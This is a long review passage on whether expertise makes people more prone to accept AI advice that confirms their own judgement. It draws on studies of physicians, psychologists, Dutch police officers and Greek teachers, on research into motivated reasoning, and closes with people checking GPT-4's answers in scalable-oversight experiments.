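Rosbach and colleagues cite the COVID-19 study by Wysocki and colleagues as evidence that people use explanations to justify their first decisions, but the study cannot show this because it did not collect first decisions. Wysocki and colleagues credit the finding to an earlier study by Kevin Bauer and colleagues, in which people held their beliefs more firmly when an explanation supported them but did not abandon those beliefs when an explanation contradicted them.

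Rosenbacke's interviews contain examples of both reactions. The AI correctly predicted repeated infections for two children whom most of the physicians had judged low-risk. For one child, a physician accepted the AI's emphasis on daycare because "that's how it was with our daughter". All eleven physicians ended with the right answer for that child. For the other, the AI emphasized family history, which did not match what the physicians believed. The same physician listed breastfeeding and vaccination as reasons to stay with "no", and only three of the eleven ended with the right answer. Rosenbacke points out that the physicians had also felt less sure about the first child, so the AI's reasons may not explain the whole difference.

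Physicians mostly did not use the AI's explanatory chart when the AI agreed with them about a child. When it disagreed, they compared the chart with their own ranking of the child's risk factors. The chart could also have revealed a mistake in their reasoning when they and the AI agreed, but only one physician went back to check.

An explanation can also make agreement less reassuring. In the COVID-19 study, 35% of participants found the tool's agreement less reassuring when it gave an explanation, while 22% found it more reassuring. Wysocki and colleagues suspect that some explanations differed from the participant's own assessment of the patient. Similarly, in the melanoma study, clinicians who agreed with the AI's melanoma diagnosis trusted it more when its reasons overlapped with theirs.

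When an AI gives the same reasons as a physician, its agreement can be weaker confirmation than it seems. If both diagnose a melanoma because of the same grey patch, both may be misreading it. If the AI relies on a different feature that does indicate melanoma, its agreement is closer to an independent opinion. People who trust the AI more because its reasons match theirs may therefore be most reassured when a shared error is most likely. None of these studies tested this directly. Rosbach and colleagues showed the AI's explanation with every estimate, so they could not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of agreement.

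Explanations do not reliably expose bad advice either. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Half of them saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the AI had used, but the heatmaps did not stop a biased model from misleading them.

Clinical training seems to help against persuasive wording. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions using an AI that could explain its predictions in plain language. DHInsights reports that some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a written explanation or pictures of similar conditions. The written explanations strongly influenced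 laypeople, even when the explanations were wrong. According to Columbia DBMI, this effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

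## Psychologists, police officers and teachers

Outside medical imaging, professionals often judge cases that no laboratory test can settle, such as how urgently a patient needs therapy or which road a robber will take. In experiments, psychologists and police officers also trusted an AI more when it agreed with them, but neither experiment scored their decisions against a correct answer. In an experiment that did have a correct answer, teachers were more willing to let a mistaken judgment stand when it came from an AI than from a colleague, but only if the judgment was too harsh.

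### Psychologists who claimed more expertise

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied mental-health triage, or deciding what care someone needs and how urgently. Participants were mental-health professionals and psychology students who knew assessment and triage procedures well. Each read about a patient and received a recommendation from a mock AI system. Bashkirova and Krpan compared how much participants trusted and accepted the recommendation when it matched their initial diagnosis and when it did not.

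Participants trusted and accepted the AI's recommendation more when it agreed with them. Those who claimed more expertise were also more sceptical when the recommendation contradicted their judgement, but this does not mean that they accepted confirming advice more readily.

Suppose, for example, that people who claim little expertise accept 80% of the advice that agrees with them and 50% of the advice that doesn't, while people who claim a lot accept 80% and 20%. If confirmation bias is measured as the gap between the two rates, it is 30 points in the first group and 60 in the second. But both groups accept confirming advice at the same rate, so they would be equally likely to keep a mistake that the AI shared.

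Whether the extra scepticism is good depends on who is right. When a psychologist and the AI disagree, the psychologist should usually overrule the AI if they are more accurate than it, and defer if they are less accurate. Among psychologists who never change their answers, the more accurate ones mostly avoid false conflict errors (giving up a correct answer), while the less accurate ones mostly make true conflict errors (rejecting a correction). Bashkirova and Krpan measured trust and acceptance, not accuracy, so their study can't distinguish between these two groups.

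It is unclear whether the people who claimed expertise were more accurate. They may have been, since the sample mixed students with working professionals, who have some reason to rate themselves higher. But people are often more confident than their skill justifies, as were the trained clinicians in the autism study and the experts in the Barrett's oesophagus study. Someone who only feels expert would also be sceptical of an AI that disagreed, as would someone who used real knowledge to defend a wrong answer.

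Bashkirova and Krpan conclude that practitioners could correct faulty AI recommendations. This is possible because their participants were reluctant to defer to AI, but practitioners would also need to recognise which recommendations are faulty. The researchers are more doubtful that an unbiased AI could correct biased practitioners. It could do so only by contradicting them, and the participants who thought themselves most expert were the least receptive to contradiction.

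### Police officers and escape routes

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a similar idea on a more practical task. Dutch police officers read about a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing, each with a map showing two places where they could go to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the two places.

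Four local departments sent the survey to about 400 officers. The final sample was 124 officers, who completed 294 scenarios in total. For each scenario, Selten and colleagues randomly varied whether the AI recommended the place officers would be expected to choose and whether it gave a reason.

The expected choice came from interviews with police officers. Interviewees said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape in fast cars by highway, so the place near the highway entrance counted as the confirming recommendation. "Confirming" therefore means matching what officers generally think. The study didn't record what each participant would have chosen before seeing the AI's recommendation.

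The match between the recommendations and participants' own professional judgement was only approximate. When Selten and colleagues asked participants to rate this match on a seven-point scale, the confirming recommendations scored about one point higher than the contradicting ones, a moderate difference. If you picked one rating at random from each condition, the contradicting recommendation would have the higher rating about a third of the time. Some officers in the contradicting condition therefore saw advice they agreed with, which probably made the measured effect of agreement smaller than the real one.

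Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, using questions such as whether the AI had used the correct information. The average ratings were:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the expected place | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| AI recommended the other place | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Overall, trust was 0.38 points lower when the AI recommended the unexpected place (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62, p = .003). Trust in these contradicting recommendations was still well above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the officers trusted both kinds but trusted the confirming kind somewhat more. Selten and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

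One imbalance between the groups may have contributed. Officers who received confirming advice without an explanation reported more trust in technology generally (5.60) than those who received contradicting advice without one (5.03), and these two groups also differed most in their trust in the recommendation. Selten and colleagues think the imbalance was too small to matter much, and suggest that the advice itself may have caused it, since an AI that agrees with you could improve your opinion of technology.

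### Automation bias or confirmation bias?

Selten and colleagues set up the experiment as a contest between automation bias and confirmation bias, and concluded that confirmation bias had won.

The trust ratings can't show whether confirmation bias or automation bias is stronger, because an officer with neither bias would also have good reason to trust the AI more when it agreed with her. An officer with severe automation bias might give the same ratings, because she could feel uneasy about a strange recommendation and follow it anyway.

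Officers' behaviour is more informative than their feelings, but the article does not report how often they followed confirming and contradicting recommendations. It reports only that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it (p = .045), a hypothesis that Selten and colleagues added after registering their plan. The link was weak, since in their regression, raising trust from 4.87 (the average for contradicting advice) to 5.25 (the average for confirming advice) raises the predicted chance of following the advice only from about 57% to 59%. The true difference in behaviour between the two kinds of advice could be much larger, because an officer who already prefers a place can go there without trusting the AI.

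The published statistics allow a rough check of whether the AI influenced officers. They imply that officers went where the AI recommended in about 58% of the scenarios. The AI recommended the unexpected place slightly more often than the expected one (162 times versus 132). If officers had ignored the AI, and at least half of them had preferred the expected place, they would have gone to the recommended place at most 50% of the time. So the AI probably changed some decisions, although officers often went against its recommendation.

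Selten and colleagues had a better comparison group, participants who chose a place without any AI recommendation, but left it out of the analysis because it could not test their registered hypotheses. This group's choices would show what officers do on their own, and so how many chose the unexpected place because the AI recommended it and how many would have chosen it anyway.

The scenarios also had no right answer. The robbers were imaginary, so an officer's decision to reject the AI's advice about which way they went can't be judged right or wrong. All the participants were police officers, and the article does not compare new recruits with veterans. It is decent evidence that people with professional experience favour advice that fits their intuition, but it doesn't show whether more experience strengthens or weakens this tendency.

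### One-sentence explanations

Explaining a recommendation made no significant difference to officers' trust. For the cash-machine robbery, the explanation for the expected place was that robbers often flee by highway, and the explanation for the other place was that going there would stop the robbers from escaping into the neighbouring town. Officers noticed the explanations and rated those recommendations as more detailed, but their average trust was only 0.13 points higher (p = .33).

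The explanations for confirming advice were unlikely to help, because they repeated what officers had said in the interviews. An officer who already thinks that robbers take the highway learns nothing from an AI that gives the same reason. The explanations for contradicting advice contained something new, and officers trusted that advice 0.25 points more when it was explained. Selten and colleagues found no significant interaction (p = .42), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, it runs against the suggestion from the COVID-19 study that explanations make people surer of decisions the tool supports.

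Selten and colleagues conclude that what officers already know matters far more than explanations do. This conclusion is uncertain because the confidence interval for the effect of explanations extends to 0.40 points, about as large as the effect of agreement. The explanation was also only one sentence long, which makes the study a weak test of explanations in general.

Their warning about biased systems is more persuasive. Police software that learns from past police decisions can pick up the same mistakes and prejudices as the officers who use it. Agreement between officer and software then adds little evidence, but an officer who trusts it has no reason to look for the error. Correcting the software would remove the shared error, but the corrected version would disagree with officers more often, and they would resist it more.

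Officers' freedom to reject AI advice also depends on their employer. Selten and colleagues cite research by Albert Meijer and others on similar crime-prediction systems in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch police treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German police could not depart as easily from their system's recommendations. An officer with strong confirmation bias and strict orders might follow every recommendation.

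### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek schoolteachers would correct a wrong mark. Each teacher saw one pupil's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system. The work deserved either 8, which made the 5 too harsh, or 2, which made it too generous.

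Finding the right mark was easy. A list beside the pupil's work showed which of its five parts were correct, so a teacher only had to count. Four correct parts meant 8 out of 10, and one meant 2. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the right one, a distance they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − correct mark|

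A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3. The table gives the averages.

| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work deserved 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Work deserved 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended further from the right answer if they thought an AI had given it. This is the study's main result. Goulas and colleagues report that the error was 22% larger, based on a difference of 0.30 marks after adjusting for teachers' region, subject and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. Either way, the effect is a fraction of a mark on a ten-point scale, though it could matter when repeated across many pupils and assignments.

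When the mark was too generous, its source made no clear difference, but the estimate is imprecise and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the two effects differed significantly when they analysed all the teachers together. A rough calculation from the separate estimates gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the difference, so the contrast between harsh and generous marks is less certain than the finding about harsh marks alone.

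On average, teachers also corrected both sources poorly. About half of the original three-point error remained when the marks were too harsh, and more than 60% remained when they were too generous. Some teachers may have disagreed with the official answer, for instance because they give credit for effort, but the results held when Goulas and colleagues moved the correct mark up or down by a point.

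Knowledge of the subject can't explain much of this, because the list already showed which answers were correct, and a parent could have counted them. The experiment therefore tests whether teachers will overrule a mark they can see is wrong, not whether they can spot an error themselves. If the error were less obvious, a teacher might rely more on the AI or more on her own judgement.

### Advice that fits a belief about the adviser

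In the police study, the AI's advice matched or contradicted what officers thought about the crime. The teachers, however, had not marked the pupil's work before seeing the 5, so they had no first judgement for the AI to confirm. Most of them would presumably have given a mark near 8 from the list alone. The harsh mark may instead have matched a belief that machines are strict.

That is an interpretation, because Goulas and colleagues did not ask teachers how strict they expected an AI to be. They asked teachers to rate whoever had given the mark on ability, fairness, good intentions, responsibility and understanding of the reasons for the mark. Teachers' ratings of a colleague changed depending on whether the mark was harsh or generous, but their ratings of the AI did not. Goulas and colleagues infer that teachers see an AI as applying fixed rules regardless of the circumstances.

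The teachers' comments are consistent with this. Three quarters of those who expressed reservations raised ethical concerns, mostly that an AI could not take account of a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or family. One wrote that AI "lacks emotional flexibility" but is fair and accurate in science. A teacher who thinks this way would find it odd for a colleague to give 5 for work worth 8 but would expect it of an AI, and so may scrutinise the AI's mark less.

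Goulas and colleagues offer the related explanation that harshness makes a grader look competent. They estimate that teachers' views of the grader's ability account for 73% of the AI's effect on harsh marks, and their views of its responsibility for 47%. (The shares total more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers analysed each separately.) Teachers rated the grader after entering their own mark, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged may have rated the grader highly to justify that decision.

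The explanation and the reported ratings also can't both be right as they stand. Perceived ability could account for the effect in the way Goulas and colleagues describe only if teachers thought an AI that marks harshly was more able than a colleague who does. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague for both harsh and generous marks, though the gap was smaller for harsh ones. The finding that teachers corrected the AI less does not depend on this explanation, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

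Believing that machines are strict would in any case be a bad reason for a teacher to leave a harsh mark alone. If a colleague always marks two points too low, a 5 from him suggests work worth 7, and a sensible teacher adjusts for it. The same applies to a machine, because an adviser behaving as expected is no evidence that the mark is right. If the teacher instead took "strict" to mean careful and exact, a low mark would be a reason to check for mistakes she had missed, but in this experiment the list would have shown her that there was only one mistake.

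A simple, direct test would be to ask teachers beforehand whether they expect an AI to mark more harshly than a colleague, then see whether those who do are more likely to leave its harsh marks unchanged. It would also help to include teachers who mark the work without any suggestion, as a registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, does. The other teachers in that trial use either an ordinary chatbot or an AI assistant that gives consistently fair or consistently harsh guidance.

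### Which teachers deferred to the AI

The difference between an AI and a colleague was largest among teachers younger than 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, those who taught humanities and those who felt confident with technology. In each of these groups, a harsh mark from an AI widened the gap by 0.44 to 0.53 points. Among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been zero.

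A clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another do not show that the groups differ, so these results do not establish that education makes people more gullible about AI. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the confidence intervals for some of the comparisons overlap. They also looked at many characteristics, which makes it more likely that a few would stand out by chance.

None of these characteristics is a good measure of skill at marking. Teaching experience comes closest, and the AI's effect did not vary significantly with how long teachers had taught. They had taught for 20 years on average, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. A doctorate might show deeper knowledge of a subject, but the teachers didn't need that knowledge because they had a list of correct answers.

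The teachers rated their own confidence with technology, much as the psychologists judged their own expertise. Psychologists who thought themselves expert in their field resisted the AI more, while teachers who thought themselves good with technology deferred to it more. These findings need not conflict, because believing that you understand patients is a reason to trust your own judgment, whereas believing that you understand computers may be a reason to trust the AI. Half the teachers rated themselves at 4 or above on a scale from −5 to 5, so the "less confident" half included many people who were quite confident.

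The humanities result is puzzling if teachers followed their opinions of AI. The teacher who thought AI was accurate in science also thought it was no good for marking humanities, yet humanities teachers were the ones who seemed to defer to it. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people rely more on advice when the standards are open to interpretation. The list left little room for interpretation in this experiment, but humanities teachers may still have relied on the advice out of habit.

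Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, was most surprised by the contrast between what teachers said and what they did. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", she told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The radiologists who read chest X-rays showed a similar contrast. This is a reason for caution about the police study, whose main result is a difference in reported trust, because an officer who says she distrusts a recommendation may still follow it.

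### Teachers who know the pupil

*Confirmation bias and trust*, an earlier study by Nazaretsky and colleagues, found teachers much less willing to defer to AI. It reports the opinions of science teachers who had used several kinds of educational AI. They were reluctant to accept a recommendation that contradicted what they already knew about their students. They also expected an AI to be absolutely correct, even on questions without a single correct answer, such as how many points an open-ended response deserves.

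The contrast is most likely due to the teachers in the two studies knowing different things. Nazaretsky and colleagues' teachers were thinking of students they had taught, while the Greek teachers were marking a stranger's work and had no earlier opinion of the pupil for the AI to contradict. The methods also differ. Nazaretsky and colleagues collected opinions and attitudes, and the Greek teachers' answers show that these can be far from behaviour. Teachers who say they would resist an AI might not do so with a mark in front of them.

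Expecting an AI to be absolutely correct could either weaken or strengthen trust in it. A teacher with this expectation may lose patience with the AI as soon as it misjudges a student they know, but may assume that a low mark it gives to a student they don't know must have some basis.

Teachers often have good reason to resist the AI because of what they know about a student. A teacher may know that a girl who failed a test had been ill, or that a boy who writes badly can explain the material well aloud. The AI usually does not have this information. This kind of expertise is the most likely to help, because it can reveal mistakes that would not be visible in the student's work.

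But "what I know about my students" can also include a low opinion formed at the start of the school year, or an assumption based on a child's name. *Teacher Biases and AI* tests for the second by measuring whether teachers mark identical work differently when the name on it changes. If they do, an AI that marks fairly will sometimes contradict a teacher, who may reject its advice because she sincerely believes she knows the child better. An AI with the same bias will confirm her judgment, giving her less reason to look at the work again.

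## Whether knowledge helps people defend what they already believe

Someone who knows a subject can find more flaws in an argument they dislike and more support for one they like, so learning more could make them better at defending a belief even if the belief is false. For example, a teacher who knows a pupil well can nearly always find a reason to overrule an AI, whether or not the AI is wrong. If knowledge works this way in general, expertise would make people more likely to accept AI advice that confirms what they already believe. Most research on this idea tests it without AI, by asking people to judge studies, arguments or tables of data that either fit or contradict their beliefs.

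*Motivated reasoning* occurs when a wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person handles evidence. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Knowledgeable people have more material for refuting such arguments. It is less obvious that expertise should make any difference when people agree with an argument, because accepting it at face value requires no knowledge.

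### Reviewers who overlooked an error

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent an invented manuscript to 75 reviewers for a psychology journal, and 67 returned a review. The manuscript described an experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their later interest in it. The journal promoted behaviourist methods, which often rely on rewards, so Mahoney assumed its reviewers would want rewards to be harmless.

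All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. In one version of the manuscript, the results favoured rewards. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two groups of children, so that rewards seemed to do harm. A third version had no results. Reviewers rated their version from 0 to 6.

| | Welcome result | Unwelcome result | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
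| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation (0 = reject, 6 = accept) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Noticed an error in the manuscript | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

The error in the last row was accidental. The manuscript said the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and its results table then listed twelve children. Reviewers didn't need a psychology degree to see the problem, but most of those who liked the result missed it. The counts in the last row are calculated from Mahoney's percentages. The difference between the first two columns is only just significant (p = .047), and would not be if one more reviewer in the first group had noticed the error.

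The error was real, so the reviewers who disliked the result did the better job. Those who welcomed it were more likely to miss the error, much as a physician may keep a mistake that the AI shares. This looks more like a lack of suspicion than active favouritism. Reviewers who saw no results made about the same recommendation as those who saw a welcome one, and noticed the error only slightly more often, although those who saw no results had just one of the two clues. An unwelcome result seems to have prompted checking that most reviewers would not otherwise have done.

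Two other groups of reviewers read ambiguous results, with a discussion that interpreted them either for or against rewards. Both groups mostly recommended rejection, and the favourable interpretation did not help. Agreeing with a paper's conclusion was therefore not enough for these reviewers to approve it.

Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their connection with the journal, and had no group of non-experts. He mentions a separate study that compared the logical reasoning of 30 scientists and 15 Protestant ministers. Both groups tended to look for confirmation, but the ministers used logic that could disprove a hypothesis almost twice as often as the scientists did. The study was small and tested abstract logic, so it shows only that scientific training doesn't guarantee that people will look for counterevidence.

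Reviewers may also be less critical of any positive finding, whatever they believe. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read a trial that reported either a positive finding or no difference. They found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods were identical. The experiment did not measure whether the finding matched their beliefs. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes an experiment on peer reviewers at a psychology conference that also suggested a preference for positive results. This preference is unlikely to explain all of Mahoney's result, because his two versions reported clear effects in opposite directions.

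### Scientists judging studies they disbelieve

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) reports a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students, followed by a survey of scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. In both studies, participants judged research to be of higher quality when it agreed with their beliefs. Among the graduate students, the effect was larger in those with stronger beliefs.

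*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, a 2013 post by the blogger ersby, describes how Koehler surveyed 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom about 74 and 39 replied, respectively. Each judged an invented telepathy experiment that was well or badly designed and had a positive or negative result. The sceptics' ratings depended somewhat more on the result than the parapsychologists' did, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < .10). But the sceptics' written comments better reflected the quality of the design, since they criticised the well-designed experiment less than the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally.

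Hergovich and colleagues (2010), in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, asked 711 psychologists to evaluate a short abstract of a study that tried to predict 40 behaviours, such as drinking alcohol. The study used either the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, or astrology. The researchers also varied the quality of the study and whether it succeeded. In the best astrology study, three astrologers independently rated the horoscopes of 187 students, while the weakest had 27 students and one astrologer. The main astrological factors predicted 15 of the 40 behaviours in the successful versions and two in the unsuccessful ones, about what chance would produce.

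The psychologists rated the astrology research more highly when it found no support for astrology. Like Koehler's survey, this experiment shows that prior beliefs can affect specialists' judgments. But it did not include laypeople, so it can't show whether specialists are more susceptible.

*Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023), a conference poster, compared the two groups' evaluations of invented findings. Beliefs about a hypothesis influenced both groups, but the influence was stronger among the scientists. The scientists were also better judges of evidence. Everyone recognised weak correlational results, but only graduate students and faculty recognised weak experimental ones. If this holds up, training can improve people's judgement of evidence while also strengthening the influence of their beliefs.

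*How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* reports the opposite pattern in a survey of researchers. Inexperienced researchers relied more often on a strong prior expectation, while the most experienced biologists relied on it less. Koehler and Hergovich would count this as less bias, but the paper treats it as a possible loss in reasoning, because it suggests that experience may weaken a researcher's sense of how to combine new data with what they already know.

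### Political knowledge

Most of the evidence that knowledge magnifies bias comes from research on politics. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, predicted that politically knowledgeable people would be more biased because they can draw on more knowledge to argue against facts and arguments they dislike. They tested this in two experiments with 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses. They measured political knowledge with a 17-question quiz, which included questions such as how large a majority Congress needs to override a presidential veto.

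The students gave their opinions on gun control or affirmative action, then rated the strength of four arguments for the policy and four against it. Taber and Lodge told them to set their feelings aside. The table shows how strongly the ratings depended on the students' prior attitudes. A value of 0 means attitudes made no difference, and 0.5 means the balance of ratings differed by half the scale between complete opponents and complete supporters.

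| | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first experiment | −0.23 (17 students) | 0.67 (24 students) |
| Gun control, first experiment | 0.69 (20) | 0.63 (19) |
| Affirmative action, second experiment | 0.26 (20) | 0.51 (24) |
| Gun control, second experiment | 0.10 (24) | 0.48 (22) |

The knowledgeable students were biased in all four tests. The least knowledgeable were clearly biased in only one test, where they were at least as biased as the others. Taber and Lodge report that knowledge significantly strengthened the effect of attitudes for affirmative action, but only marginally for gun control in the second experiment and not at all in the first. Each group had about 20 students, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

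In Taber and Lodge's experiments, knowledgeable students and students with strong attitudes spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When asked to list their thoughts in the second experiment, students listed more about arguments they disagreed with than about those they agreed with, and nearly all of these extra thoughts were critical. Knowledgeable students showed this pattern more strongly. When they could choose which arguments to read, they picked sources on their own side 70% to 75% of the time.

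The students' knowledge was not randomly assigned, and people who follow politics probably differ from others in other ways too. The quiz also tested general political knowledge. Knowing how a veto works does not make a student an expert on whether gun control reduces crime, so these results can't be applied directly to specialists judging questions in their own field.

### Numeracy and gun control

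Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers, rather than knowledge. They gave 1,111 American adults a numeracy test and then showed them the results of an invented experiment. Some participants saw results for a skin rash cream, and others saw results on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime.

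Kahan and colleagues chose the problem's numbers so that two shortcuts led to the wrong answer. Suppose that 200 of 300 people who used the cream got better, compared with 90 of 120 who didn't use it. Users improved less often (67%) than non-users (75%). But the cream seems to work if you compare only the 200 users who got better with the 100 who got worse, or with the 90 non-users who got better. The researchers also switched the column labels for half the participants, so that the correct answer was sometimes "better" and sometimes "worse".

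When the problem was about a skin cream, the most numerate participants did much better than the rest. When it was about a gun ban, answers became less accurate and split along political lines, most widely among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues conclude that these people used their skill selectively. Probably, a numerate person who dislikes what the table seems to show works out the percentages, while one who likes it stops at the first impression. A less numerate person would get the problem wrong either way.

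Later research has cast doubt on the role of skill in this finding. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with 746 Western Europeans, using immigration policy instead of guns. They again found that political outlook affected how people interpreted data, but found no evidence that the most numerate were more polarised. The change of country and topic could explain the difference, since immigration may divide Europeans differently from how guns divide Americans.

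Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate the effect while testing a way to reduce bias. A guest post on Kahan's website (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017) disputed this and questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. The evidence that people read politically charged data in their own side's favour is therefore stronger than the evidence that skill with numbers makes them do it more.

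### When harsher scrutiny is correct

A psychologist has good reason to doubt a study finding that horoscopes predict drinking habits, because decades of evidence make a flaw in the study more likely than a real effect. Experts may therefore judge unwelcome studies harshly because they know more, without any wish to protect their beliefs. MacCoun (1998), in a review of how people interpret research, accepts that such bias is defensible under some conditions.

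To see how far this defence holds, suppose that 80% of drug studies are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 20% have a hidden flaw and are right only half the time. A novice has no idea whether a new drug works, and an expert thinks it has a 5% chance of working. Both then read a study whose methods look fine.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the drug works, before any study | 50% | 5% |
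| Chance that a study is sound, if it finds that the drug works | 80% | 53% |
| Chance that a study is sound, if it finds that the drug fails | 80% | 87% |
| Chance that the drug works, after a positive study | 82% | 19% |
| Chance that the drug works, after one positive and one negative study | 50% | 5% |

The expert should trust the same methods much less when she dislikes the result (53% against 87%). A study whose result she dislikes is also over three times as likely to be flawed, so she has more reason to look for errors in it. Koehler's scientists and Hergovich's psychologists behaved this way, so we can't tell from their quality ratings whether they were biased.

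The positive study should still raise her belief that the drug works from 5% to 19%, because it multiplies the odds by about 4.6 for both readers. She would be wrong to use her belief twice, first to mark the study down and then to justify ignoring it. If she decides that the study is only 53% likely to be sound and weighs its result accordingly, she reaches 11% instead of 19%. If she does the same with a negative study, which she judges 87% likely to be sound, then reading one of each takes her from 5% down to about 2%, so balanced evidence makes her more certain of what she already believed.

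Changes in belief are therefore a better test than ratings of quality. Taber and Lodge measured students' attitudes before and after they read the balanced arguments. On affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third ended up on average 27% further from neutral and the least knowledgeable 20% further, so knowledge made little difference. On gun control, only the knowledgeable became more extreme. Attitudes to policy also depend on values, so it is hard to say how far an argument should move them. Taber and Lodge themselves have some sympathy with the rational explanation, because political arguments often come from opponents who want to mislead.

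Factual estimates are easier to assess. McDiarmid (2021) asked 1,096 psychologists to estimate the size of effects that several laboratories were about to retest, and then showed them the results. They changed their estimates substantially, but not enough. This suggests that they gave their prior beliefs somewhat too much weight, though they were far from refusing to learn. HWS News' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025) describes research by Stephanie Anglin that found people were more willing to revise their beliefs when the contrary evidence was high quality, as a rational reader would be.

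Kahan's experiment separates the two explanations in another way. He asked participants what the numbers in a table showed, not whether gun bans work. Someone with excellent reasons to think that bans reduce crime might doubt the data, but misreading which percentage is higher would still be an error. Paying people for correct answers would be a further test, because money should reduce bias that comes from wanting a particular answer but have little effect on bias that comes from honest prior knowledge.

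The rational defence also assumes that the expert's confidence is justified. Parapsychologists and sceptics each marked down the other side's evidence, but they cannot both be right about telepathy. Both might have been updating correctly from their starting beliefs, in which case at least one side had made its mistake earlier, in becoming so sure.

### Questions on which the expert has nothing to defend

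Kahan and colleagues argue that identity rarely interferes with reasoning. They expect people who understand science better to use that ability to reach better conclusions on questions that don't divide Americans by party, such as whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. In three of Taber and Lodge's four tests, students who felt weakly about the issue showed no clear bias. So neither study gives much reason to expect knowledge to magnify bias on a technical question where no political identity is at stake, such as a radiologist's judgment of whether a scan shows an aneurysm.

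The radiologist does have a stake, though a smaller one, because she has already given an answer and may not want to look careless. None of these experiments isolated that motive. Their participants were defending beliefs they had held for months or years, and an answer given a minute ago may be much easier to abandon.

Knowledge could help people defend their beliefs even without a political motive. An expert whom an AI contradicts can think of more reasons why it might be wrong, which fits the finding that psychologists who claimed more expertise were more sceptical. On technical questions, though, many of those reasons will be good. Thinking of them would lead her to reject some correct advice (true conflict errors) but also keep her from accepting some wrong advice (false conflict errors). We can't predict from research on political arguments which effect would be larger.

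These experiments give less reason to think that experts would accept more wrong advice that agrees with them. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students spent their extra effort attacking arguments they disliked. Mahoney's reviewers more closely resemble a physician whose view the AI supports. They had the training to judge the study and needed only simple arithmetic to see the error, but three quarters of those who liked the result missed it.

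## Evaluators who see the AI's answer before they check it

Mahoney's reviewers and Taber and Lodge's students already held their beliefs when the experiments began. People who evaluate a language model often have no opinion about a question until they read the model's answer. They can then adopt that answer as their own belief and judge later evidence against it. This often happens in *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

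### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions for each problem, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

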